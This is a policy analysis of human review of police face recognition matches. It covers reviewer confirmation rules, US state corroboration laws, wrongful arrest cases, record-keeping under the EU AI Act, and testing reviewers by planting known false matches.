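| Rule for confirming a match | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
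| Both of two reviewers must confirm | 81% | 4% |
| A third reviewer decides if two disagree | 97% | 10% |
| Either of two reviewers is enough | 99% | 36% |
| Any two of five reviewers are enough | Almost 100% | 26% |

Letting a third person break ties recovers most of the true matches but more than doubles the false ones, compared with requiring two reviewers to agree on a match. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, found across three tests that following the majority was the best way to combine people's answers. Majority voting suits an agency that wants the most correct answers overall, but not one that considers a wrongful arrest much worse than a missed lead.

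The last row in the table shows that an agency with a two-person rule will confirm more false matches than it would with a single reviewer if it shows a match to five people and acts on any two confirmations. An examiner who feels sure of a match may, in good faith, keep asking colleagues until one agrees. To prevent this, the agency should assign the reviewers in advance and have the software close the match after one rejection.

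Before an arrest or a stop, the safest rule is Utah's, under which a disagreement between reviewers means there is no match to report. Discussion may show that the disagreement had a simple cause, such as a shadow that one reviewer took for a scar. The agency could then look for a better image and give it to two new reviewers who don't know the history. It should not let the first two talk until one gives in, because the pressure to agree usually favours the more senior or more confident reviewer.

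Having a third reviewer break a tie is easier to defend when a mistake would do little harm, such as when the next step is to look for more footage. The third reviewer should see the images but not the earlier answers, because hearing that "Sergeant Jones thinks it's him, but the trainee isn't sure" would largely determine their answer.

### An operator and an officer in the street

In live use, the two obvious reviewers are the operator watching the system and the officer who would approach the person. The EU's rule allows the operator to be one of the two. Under British guidance, the officer should decide, with the operator's help as needed, but they don't both have to confirm the match. Whether their checks amount to two separate reviews depends on what each person sees and when.

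If the officer receives only a radio message such as "man in a red jacket, heading for the station", there is only one reviewer. The officer can find the man described but cannot tell whether he is the person on the watchlist.

If the system sends the officer the same two images that the operator has, both can compare them. However, any problem with the camera image, such as glare or an odd angle, will affect both comparisons, and the officer may be viewing the image on a much smaller screen.

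An officer who compares the watchlist photograph with the person walking past may see the face from several angles and notice the person's build or approximate age. Poor lighting at the camera would mislead only the operator. The operator's and officer's errors should therefore be less correlated, but an old watchlist photograph or a very close resemblance could still fool both. Passport officers' errors have shown that comparing a photograph with a live person is also difficult.

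Crowds may interfere with face matching less than expected. In the first experiment in *Queues, crowds, and angry mobs*, participants in a virtual airport matched faces about as accurately with an agitated crowd as with an orderly queue. In all conditions, however, they were less accurate when the faces belonged to different people, and mistaking two people for the same person is the error that leads to a wrongful stop. Unlike a real crowd, a virtual one also can't jostle an officer or hide the person being watched.

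Time is a more serious constraint. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 21 seconds to cover 30 metres. If the operator takes 10 seconds to compare the faces and then alerts an officer 30 metres away, the officer has about 11 seconds, which is barely enough to read the message, find the person and make a separate judgement. If the operator and the officer receive the alert at the same time, the officer has nearly twice as long.

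Simultaneous alerts would also make blind review possible. Each person could press "same", "different" or "unsure" without seeing the other's answer, and the system would signal the officer to approach only if both pressed "same". Most current arguments about speed apply only to making the second reviewer wait for the first. Police could also gain time by placing officers further from the camera.

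An officer who learns that the operator has already confirmed the match is doing an open review under time pressure. The officer may also rely on the operator, assuming the operator had a better view, while the operator relies on the officer to look properly before stopping anyone. Police could avoid this by using two operators who answer separately, possibly at different sites, and letting the officer cancel the stop after seeing the person. This requires more staff, but it makes the officer's look at the person an extra safeguard instead of a hurried second confirmation.

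If the second reviewer doesn't answer before the person has left, the match should lapse even if the first reviewer confirmed it. Accepting a single confirmation would remove the second check in the cases where the first reviewer was most rushed.

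## What may be done once reviewers confirm a match

Even two careful reviewers can confirm a match to someone who only looks like the offender. Many American rules therefore let police treat a confirmed match as a reason to investigate, but require other evidence before an arrest. The EU's bans on decisions based solely on a system's output have a similar aim. How well the American rules protect people depends on what counts as other evidence, which most of them do not define.

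### State rules against relying on a match alone

American police need probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. This means reasonable grounds to suspect someone, which is much less than the proof a conviction requires. *The Face of Criminality*, a law review survey by Jones, lists ten states where a face recognition result can't be the only basis for probable cause: Alabama, Colorado, Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Indiana has a rule about lineups instead. The wording of these rules varies, and a witness picking the suspect from a photo lineup would probably supply the missing evidence in some states but not others.

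| State | What a match alone cannot support | Other evidence required | Would a photo lineup count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Probable cause or an arrest | Any other lawfully obtained information and evidence | Probably |
| Washington | Probable cause | Any other lawfully obtained information and evidence | Probably |
| Maryland | Probable cause or a positive identification | "Additional, independently obtained evidence" | Disputed |
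| Virginia | Any part of the case for a warrant | Enough for probable cause without the match | Probably |
| Indiana | A lineup | Evidence that the suspect committed the crime | No, police need the evidence first |

Washington's *RCW 43.386.080* and Alabama's *SB56* (2022) require only that the evidence used alongside a match be lawful. That evidence can be weak or come from the match itself. For example, a detective could show the matched face to a witness and count the witness's answer as the second piece of evidence.

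Neither text expressly bars counting a reviewer's confirmation of the match as other evidence. Doing so would defeat the purpose of that requirement, though, because a second look at the same two images doesn't produce any new fact about the crime.

Maryland's rule is stricter. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182*, police need additional, independently obtained evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Taken literally, this means the other evidence must be enough by itself, so the match adds nothing to the case for an arrest. A prosecutor would argue that the word "supports", which the law uses to describe how the other evidence relates to the match, suggests that the two can be combined. Prosecutors in Maryland may use face recognition results only to obtain a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, not at trial.

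Virginia bars police from citing a match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant, though the defence may use a match to show innocence. Jones considers this too restrictive for the police. The rule can also disadvantage suspects, because a magistrate may read that a witness identified someone without learning that software picked that person first. Detroit's settlement instead requires detectives to attach the face recognition report to the warrant request.

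The US Constitution may set a minimum standard for arrests in every state. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a fraudulent cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused to grant the detective qualified immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove his allegations, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

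Meredith's ruling concerns a match unsupported by other evidence. It doesn't settle whether a match and a lineup together are enough, a question the court in Porcha Woodruff's case also left open.

### Why a lineup adds little after a search

A lineup normally tests a suspicion that police formed for some other reason, such as a tip or a stolen phone. After a face search, the suspicion itself rests on appearance, and the lineup largely repeats it:

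1. The software ranks the people in the database by how much they resemble the offender's image.
2. If the offender is not in the database, the highest-ranked faces belong to innocent people who look like him. A reviewer picks the closest.
3. Police put that person's photograph among several others, known as fillers, who typically fit only a general description of the offender.
4. The witness compares the faces with a memory of the offender. The innocent suspect looks more like the offender than the fillers do, so an honest witness is likely to pick him.
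5. Police now have two identifications, but both come from the same resemblance.

A witness's lineup pick is weaker evidence of guilt when police found the suspect through a face search, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. The witness picks an innocent suspect 7% of the time if police found him through a tip and he looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, but 50% of the time if a face search found him and he is a close lookalike. If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the lineup, a pick raises the chance that he is guilty to 91% after a tip but only 58% after a face search.

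Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post (*Arrested by AI*, 2025) that the software may select someone who looks so much like the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan made much the same point in the Woodruff case. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests they list to lineups contaminated in this way.

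Choosing lineup fillers from the same candidate list might protect an innocent suspect, who would no longer be the only close lookalike and so would get a smaller share of the mistaken picks. But it would also make the task harder for a witness who did see the offender, and witnesses could still pick the wrong person.

Maryland forbids police to tell a witness, before a lineup, that face recognition identified a particular suspect. This removes one source of pressure, because a witness who knows the search result may defer to it. But a witness who has never heard of the search can still pick an innocent suspect who resembles the culprit.

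The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants stricter rules in Maryland. In August 2024, the ACLU of Maryland asked the State Police to forbid arrests based on a match followed by a lineup. In a letter to the Montgomery County police, the ACLU (2026) objected that the county's policy still required independent evidence without defining it. It asked the county to adopt Detroit's evidence rules for lineups and arrests, and to apply them to an officer's comparison of the photographs as well as to a witness's identification.

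Section 35-33-4.5-8 of the Indiana Code bars a lineup after a face search unless other evidence supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The rule took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The rule doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, or apply when a detective compares the photographs personally and skips the lineup.

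A ban on early lineups could stop a witness who spent hours with the offender from quickly clearing an innocent person by firmly rejecting the photograph. A narrower rule could keep that benefit by letting police treat a rejection as evidence against the match, but not a pick as support for an arrest. A pick might still make the detective more confident, however, which is a reason to prefer Indiana's approach.

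### How often police arrest without other evidence

The best figures on whether police follow these rules come from a January 2025 Washington Post investigation. Its reporters identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them supplied records of cases where the technology had led to arrests. Records from 17 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this contradicted the department's own policy.

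Fifteen of 23 is the share of departments that did this at least once, not the share of arrests that lacked evidence. If all 17 departments with thin records had always corroborated their matches, the share of departments would be 15 of 40, or 38%. If each of the 17 had failed to do so at least once, it would be 80%. The departments that keep and release records may also differ from the rest. Even 38% is high for a practice that most of these departments' policies forbid.

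The Washington Post didn't count an officer's judgement that two photographs showed the same person, or a witness's selection of the suspect's photograph, as independent evidence. Some departments disagreed, saying that officers can make that judgement. Police in Florence, Kentucky, the department Osorio is suing, had arrested people without independent corroboration in four cases. One defendant pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said that officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods".

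As the guilty plea shows, police may arrest the right person even without corroboration. But some officers seem to have trusted the software far too much. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and in another they wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

### Four arrests and the evidence against them

Two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Matthew Shute, a transit detective, ran a blurry still of one attacker through facial recognition software. A hood and surgical mask hid part of the man's face. The search returned several candidates, and Shute chose Christopher Gatlin and built a case against him. The Post's account mentions no separate examiner who checked Shute's choice.

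Police then showed a lineup to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He set Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man. A second detective urged him to imagine the men in stocking caps, and he changed his answer to Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the case.

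The city's policy said officers shouldn't use a search result as the sole basis for any decision. Police could claim to have followed it, since they also had a witness, but the judge found that they had broken accepted lineup practice by steering the witness. The search system's manual also called for a high-quality image, and the image police used plainly wasn't one.

In 2019 and 2020, someone impersonated customers at several Maryland bank branches and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed an image of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a face search and replied with Kimberlee Williams's name. According to the ACLU, which wrote on her behalf, the bank and a Montgomery County detective, Michael Adami, each compared the photographs. Another detective had noted that the identification needed separate verification, but there is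 no sign that anyone carried it out.

Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The detectives had her criminal record, which listed an Oklahoma employer and no previous contact with Maryland. Her public Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the first withdrawals. In a related case, a fraudulent cheque named a payee with no connection to the accounts, and police seem not to have pursued this lead. In his application for charges, Adami left out the face search and wrote that the bank had "developed" Williams as the suspect. She spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors in three counties dropped their cases. Her story became public only in April 2026.

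Montgomery County had no face recognition policy at the time, and Maryland's statute came three years later. The ACLU argues that Adami lacked probable cause and misled the magistrate, but the time limit for a malicious prosecution claim has passed.

The current statute might not have helped her either. It covers software used "by or at the direction of a law enforcement agency", and a search run for a bank may fall outside that definition. Bank fraud is also not on the list of crimes for which Maryland police may run a search themselves. A bank could therefore give a detective a match that the police were not allowed to produce, and the detective could argue that the rule on corroboration didn't apply. The ACLU wants Montgomery County to refuse all results from outside searches.

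Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon in 2024 over an incident in which someone targeted a child at a McDonald's. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says he lived more than 300 miles away and became a suspect only because software put him on a list of possible matches. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that, according to case notes, the person who ran the search described the result as a "93% match". An officer could easily mistake that similarity score for a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

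Dillon alleges that the investigating officer left important evidence of his innocence out of the warrant application and skipped routine steps that would have cleared him. The department's policy called search results investigative leads, but he says it gave officers no clear rules for checking them. Florida isn't among Jones's ten states, so Dillon's case depends mainly on the Constitution and on a court accepting his version of events.

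In July 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau on suspicion of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The Post reports that face recognition had correctly identified him as the man in the bank's footage. But the footage showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the day of the fraud, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. His lawyer says that police never checked his bank accounts or the time of the transaction. He spent three days in jail.

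Vernau isn't on Yu and Wessler's list of 14 wrongful arrests, which covers only people whom the software matched wrongly. A count of false matches will miss people like him, though a correct match to the wrong footage can also put an innocent person in jail.

### Corroboration and better image review

A better comparison of the faces might have prevented some of these arrests, but evidence about the crime itself would have been more reliable.

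| Arrest | Would better image review have stopped it? | Would a search for other evidence have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gatlin | Probably, by rejecting the hooded and masked image | Yes, if police had needed more than the lineup |
| Kimberlee Williams | Possibly | Yes, she was in another state |
| Dillon | Unclear | Probably, if his account is right |
| Vernau | No, the match was correct | Yes, his bank records would have cleared him |

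Better image review would have helped most in Gatlin's case, because a trained examiner should have refused to search the image at all. At least two people compared the photographs before Williams was arrested, but a later comparison found visible differences in the two women's noses, eyes and moles, so a skilled examiner might have rejected the match. An agency couldn't rely on an examiner to reject a closer lookalike.

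These cases show that corroboration is necessary after a confirmed match. They can't be used to count the innocent people good examiners have protected, because nobody is arrested when an examiner rejects a false match.

Corroboration can fail too, if police look only for evidence that supports the match. Adami noted in the application that Williams had a previous arrest for writing bad cheques, which may have looked like support for the match but was not evidence that he had entered a bank in Maryland. None of the state rules in the first table expressly requires police to look for evidence against the match, such as proof that the suspect was elsewhere. A detective could satisfy the looser rules with one weak supporting fact and ignore a strong alibi.

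The other wrongful arrests on Yu and Wessler's list suggest that contrary evidence is often easy to find. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to someone else. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who had never been to North Dakota, became a suspect in a bank fraud there after a Fargo detective decided she looked like the woman in the footage. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), and she is suing for $10 million.

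Meeting the suspect before an arrest would sometimes reveal a false match. The detective in the Woodruff case realized her mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff. In London, officers who stopped Shaun Thompson after a live alert could at least ask who he was, although they handled his answers badly. American detectives who obtain a warrant for someone in a distant state may not see that person until the person has spent weeks in jail.

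However, checking an alibi can't replace finding evidence that links the suspect to the crime. Police first approached Gatlin eight months after the assault, and by then he could say only that he thought he had been at home with his family. Many innocent people couldn't give a better alibi. A good rule would require police to find reliable evidence connecting the suspect to the crime and to check the obvious facts that could rule the suspect out.

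### What strict rules cost the police

Police say face recognition has helped them solve difficult and serious cases, and there is little reason to doubt it. Charles Sydnor, the Maryland senator who sponsored the state's law and has long criticised the technology, told The Baltimore Banner that he saw some promise in its use after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But federal investigators in that inquiry also gathered phone location data and social media posts, according to the Post. The inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions, so police can evidently corroborate matches and still use them on a large scale.

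A murder case in Cleveland shows the possible consequences more clearly. Police had footage of the killing and of another man who they thought fitted the killer's description, and a Clearview AI search led them to Qeyeon Tolbert. They used the identification to get a warrant for his girlfriend's home, where they say they found more evidence. Futurism's *Panopticon Problems* reported that a judge suppressed the match and all evidence that resulted from the warrant. Unless a higher court reverses such a ruling, prosecutors may be unable to use evidence that could convict a killer.

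The same evidence might have been admissible if police had found another link to Tolbert before asking for the warrant. This is the usual answer to the claim that strict rules cause prosecutions to fail, and it works when there is another link to find. But some crimes leave only an image, and in those cases a rule requiring independent evidence will let some offenders go free, which better police work cannot always prevent.

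The rules can also keep police from getting records that could confirm the match or clear the suspect. Jones explains that the Supreme Court requires a warrant for a phone's location history. A warrant requires probable cause, which a match alone can't supply under a sole-basis rule. Legislators could allow a narrow request covering only the hour and place of the crime, but this would expose every close lookalike to a search of their phone records. Police can often avoid the problem by starting with public posts, employers and evidence they already hold.

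Police have more reason to hurry when a suspect is dangerous. If they think they have found a murderer, they won't want to wait for laboratory results, and someone may die if the arrest comes a week late. Since sole-basis rules generally restrict only steps that need probable cause, officers can still watch the person while they look for other evidence, though a small department may not have the staff to do this for long. Urgency is much harder to argue in a bank fraud case such as Kimberlee Williams's, where more than a year passed between the bank's report to police and her arrest.

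## Recording reviews and testing whether they catch errors

A decent record would show in minutes whether anyone separately verified the match in Kimberlee Williams's case. But even perfect records can't show how many false matches reviewers let through, so an agency has to measure that by testing reviewers on pairs of faces with known answers.

### What a record should contain

An outsider who wants to judge a review has to be able to repeat it. The record should therefore include:

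- both images exactly as the reviewer saw them, with any cropping or editing, plus the originals
- everything else on the screen, such as the similarity score, the other candidates, a name or a criminal record
- each reviewer's answer, how confident they were, when they opened the images and when they answered
- the order of the answers, whether the second reviewer could see the first one's, and any answer that changed
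- what the agency then did, and anything that later showed the match to be right or wrong

The software can log most of this automatically. Timestamps are especially useful for spotting a review that didn't really happen, as when a second reviewer confirms forty matches in a row, each one second after opening the pair of faces.

The outcome is harder to collect because it may emerge months later in another department's files. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that high-risk systems record both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person took. That isn't quite enough for a face match, because "no arrest" could mean either that a reviewer rejected the match or that the reviewers confirmed it and the detective found no other evidence.

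### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to remote biometric identification systems from 2 December 2027, requires that these systems be able to log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Washington and Colorado law includes a general duty to keep records, while Maryland law lists what prosecutors must disclose.

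| What an outsider needs | AI Act, Article 12(3) | Washington and Colorado | Maryland disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images compared | Probe image only | Depends on the agency's policy | Results that led to further investigation |
| Scores and background shown | No | Depends on the agency's policy | Not listed |
| Who reviewed the match | Yes | Depends on the agency's policy | Not listed |
| Each answer, its timing and order | No | Depends on the agency's policy | Not listed |
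| The final action | No | Depends on the agency's policy | Not listed |

The biggest gap in Article 12(3) is that it doesn't require logs to record the reviewers' answers. If a log lists two names, both reviewers may have confirmed the match, or one may have rejected it and been ignored by the deployer. Article 12(3) also doesn't require logs to include the stored image that the system matched with the probe. If police later delete that entry from the watchlist, nobody can reconstruct the comparison. Providers may log more than the minimum, and good ones probably will.

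The duty to log names refers to verification under Article 14(5), the two-person rule. If a national law exempts police from that rule, it is unclear whether the system must still log the name of the one person who checked the match.

*Record-Keeping*, by the software company BAUER GROUP, summarises Article 26(6) as requiring deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is short for criminal cases. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams more than a year after the theft he was accused of, and he sued even later.

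Colorado Revised Statutes require records "sufficient to facilitate public reporting and auditing" of compliance with the agency's own policies, and Washington's wording is nearly identical. An agency whose policy doesn't mention the order of answers therefore has no reason to record it. The Washington State Legislature also requires agencies to state in a public report how long they keep their data, but lets them choose the period.

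The Washington State Legislature's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* and the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service by agencies* require an agency that used face recognition on a defendant to disclose this to the defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial". Neither provision mentions the reviewer, so a defence lawyer who wants the reviewer's notes has to seek them under the ordinary rules of evidence.

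Maryland goes further by requiring prosecutors to name each system and database and disclose all results that led to further investigative action (*Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504*, 2024). This duty doesn't seem to cover the candidates the reviewer passed over. In a case like Robert Williams's, the defence would get his photograph but not the hundreds of others on the two lists, so it couldn't argue that another candidate looked more like the thief.

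Prosecutors can also lose a case because a record is missing. In August 2025 the Appellate Court of Maryland reversed the conviction of a man named Johnson, whom police had identified with face recognition. Prosecutors disclosed the search only days before his trial, and they couldn't name the software or say whether it had produced other leads. The Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025), written by people who had filed a brief supporting Johnson, reports that the trial judge offered to postpone the trial. The appeal court held that a postponement wouldn't have made the trial fair, because the state had nothing more to hand over. Berman's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026) suggests that Maryland's rules may persuade courts well beyond the state.

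Prosecutors throughout the United States must disclose evidence that favours the defence and could affect the outcome of the case. A reviewer's opinion that two matched photographs show different people seems to qualify only if someone recorded it.

### Why the rejection rate says little

The easiest figure to publish is the share of matches that reviewers reject. It reveals very little about how good they are. Suppose two units each review 1,000 matches and reject 50:

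| Invented example | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches among the 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| False matches rejected | 50 | 50 |
| False matches confirmed | 0 | 150 |
| Share of confirmed matches that are false | 0% | 16% |

Both units rejected 5% of matches, but Unit A caught every false match and Unit B missed three-quarters of them. Every rejection in this example was correct, but a third unit could have the same rejection rate after rejecting 50 true matches and catching no false ones.

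The Montgomery County Police Department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* lists 71 searches in 2025, of which 26 produced a lead. One system produced leads in 20 of 41 searches and the other in 6 of 30. The first system searches driving licences as well as arrest photographs, while the second searches only arrest photographs, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers were stricter with the second. The report gives no reason for any of the 45 searches without a lead. It also lists the person's race as unknown for 18 of the 26 leads, so readers cannot use it to check whether errors affect one group more than others.

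Live use offers slightly better evidence, because officers who stop someone usually find out who it is. If operators reject *R* alerts and officers discover another *X* false matches only after a stop, the operators missed at least *X*/(*X* + *R*) of the false matches. With 15 rejections and 5 mistaken stops, the miss rate is at least 25%. It would be higher if some of the rejected alerts were correct matches. British forces that follow the College of Policing's definitions already count both *X* and *R*, so they could publish this figure now.

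Having two reviewers check the same matches separately can also help estimate how many false matches both miss. Suppose one rejects 50 matches, the other rejects 60, and 40 of these are the same. If every rejection is right and each reviewer's misses are independent of the other's, there were about 50 × 60 ÷ 40 = 75 false matches. The reviewers caught 70 between them, so both missed about five. But close lookalikes tend to fool both reviewers, so this estimate is too low.

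### Planting false matches in routine work

The more direct method is to mix known false matches into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they confirm. Someone outside the review team would choose pairs of different people whom the agency's software scores as a match. The system would add these pairs to the queue at unpredictable times, record the reviewers' answers, and withdraw each case before anyone could act on it. It could then show the reviewer the right answer, which reviewers seldom learn in real cases.

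Each planted pair must come from two different people. Two records under different names may belong to one person who committed fraud, so checking fingerprints or using volunteers is safer than relying on names alone.

Suppose the reviewers confirm 30 of 200 planted false matches, a miss rate of 15%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Three mistakes in 20 cases would also give a 15% miss rate, but the interval would be about 5% to 36%.

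Small units would have serious difficulty running a test this large. Montgomery County, for example, would nearly quadruple its workload by adding 200 planted cases to its 71 real searches. A state could run one test for all its police forces, but the result would describe the average reviewer, and a few very bad ones might go unnoticed.

A miss rate makes the rejection rate useful. If reviewers reject *R* of *N* real matches, confirm a share *m* of the false ones and wrongly reject a share *e* of the true ones, then:

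number of false matches ≈ (*R* − *eN*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *e*)

Suppose a unit rejects 50 of 1,000 matches and its miss rate is 15%, meaning it confirms 15% of false matches. If it never rejects a true match, there were about 59 false matches, and it confirmed nine of them. If it wrongly rejects 2% of true matches, there were only about 36 false matches, and it confirmed five. The agency therefore also needs to plant known true matches to measure how often reviewers reject them. This also keeps reviewers from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything.

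AESIA recommends something similar, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people overseeing it. But it would allow this only in test environments, because an error planted during real work could lead to a real mistake. That caution makes sense for an insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, but is less convincing for a retrospective face search, where the software can easily hold back the result until it has removed the planted cases. Testing during live searches is harder, since a planted alert may occupy the operator just as a wanted person walks past.

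In a test held outside routine work, reviewers may look more carefully because they know they are being tested, and the mix of cases is usually different. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. A test with equal numbers of true and false matches will therefore overstate how often reviewers catch false matches if they rarely see them in their routine work.

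The same effect means that regularly planting false matches could make reviewers better at catching errors. If 50 of 1,000 matches from actual searches are false, planting another 50 raises the share of false matches from 5% to 9.5%. The improvement might not last if the agency stopped planting them.

### What airports have learned

For many years, airports have tested screeners by inserting a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. It also shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback. At many EU airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

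Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted threats. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. After correcting for the extra missed threats they had deliberately included, they found that 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

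Earlier research found that screeners recognise some planted images because they look artificial. This can inflate the hit rate, and it may teach screeners to look for bad editing instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. Of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, 65% had a problem, compared with 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

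Recognition would distort a test of face reviewers in the same way. If they recognized a third of the 200 planted pairs as fakes and rejected them all, their 30 mistakes would have come from the other 133 or so, and their miss rate on pairs they took to be real would be 22.5% rather than 15%. Planted faces wouldn't need editing, but a reviewer might still notice unusually good lighting, a volunteer who has appeared before, or a case that no detective ever asks about. A large and changing stock of images helps prevent this. In the recitals of an old aviation security regulation, the European Commission suggested reviewing the requirements for planted images at least every two years, with particular attention to the size of the image library.

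Planted pairs can also be too easy. Two random strangers of the same age and sex often look quite different, whereas the software's real errors are more likely to involve lookalikes or poor images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that the software's errors occur on challenging cases that people may be unable to correct. A reviewer could reject every easy pair in the test and still confirm most of the real false matches. Using pairs of different people that the agency's software has scored above its threshold, with images as poor as those the agency usually handles, would reduce this problem.

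### What recent audits have published

The government audits and reports since 2024 described below give some useful numbers, but no error rate for the people who review face matches. Detroit's audit of past cases, whose findings remain unpublished, was not designed to produce one either.

Virginia's 2022 law came closest to testing whether reviews catch errors. Police had to report how many searches returned a candidate list and how often an examiner then offered a lead, so the public could have worked out how often examiners found nobody suitable. The legislature also wanted recommendations on the use of a second examiner. But the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, and it made no recommendations because it lacked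 data.

A report that lists no searches doesn't always mean that none took place. The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists none for 2025, but when the department surveyed local and campus police, three of the 154 forces in its analysis said they had used face recognition. Two had withheld their figures because of ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third hadn't known that it had to report.

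Virginia's 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026, according to the *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council. Its reporting duties, its ban on citing a match in a warrant application and its penalties for operators ended with it. For campus police, the replacement text in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* contains no reporting duty, but it forbids them to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly allows it.

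Unlike most states, Montana asks for the number of arrests and convictions that result from searches. The Montana Department of Justice's *Legislative Report Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* (2025) says that no agency reported any use of facial recognition between July 2024 and June 2025.

The DHS inspector general audited how border officers handle false identity documents and impostors. Biometric Update's *Inspector General finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* reports that the audit found unclear training requirements and patchy case records. The audit's targeted sample of 60 was too small and selective to yield an error rate for officers in general. A separate review rated the TSA's face recognition as highly accurate. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), the reviewers noted that the agency could change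 its system to log data for testing, which suggests that it didn't normally do so.

### Who can demand the figures

Maryland gives outsiders the clearest access. Each police agency that uses face recognition must audit its compliance every year and keep the results and working papers for at least three years. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Procedure § 2-505* (2025) lets the attorney general, the public defender, a state's attorney, a US attorney or someone they designate demand these records. A public defender could use them to find out whether anyone verified the matches. But the audit covers compliance, and a unit could comply fully while confirming every false match. The annual public report described in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Procedure § 2-510* (2025) doesn't have to include rejections or mistakes either.

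Washington and Colorado require records good enough for an audit, but their record-keeping provisions don't name an auditor. In the EU, Article 26(10) of the AI Act will require police to document each retrospective search and, on request, show the file, minus sensitive operational data, to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Those authorities could ask how often reviewers make mistakes. But neither the AI Act nor the three states' laws require police to plant test cases, so a force that has never tested its reviewers could truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

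The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, has sections on audits, logging searches, and testing for accuracy and bias, and would make some federal grants depend on compliance. The state statutes do not cover private shops, whose figures are likely to become public only if a regulator investigates, as the FTC did with Rite Aid.

The disclosure rights in Washington, Colorado and Maryland also apply only if there is a court case. If police question someone because of a false match and then release them without charge, those provisions give that person no right to learn that a reviewer confirmed the match.

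## Whether required human review protects people or mainly justifies the technology

Supporters and opponents of required review both lack the most useful number, a published error rate for reviewers. Critics claim that reviewers catch few errors, and that the requirement increases use of the technology because officials and the public accept a system more readily when a person checks it. Each claim needs its own evidence. An experiment on comparing faces can test the claim about errors, but it can't show whether a city council bought the software because of a review rule.

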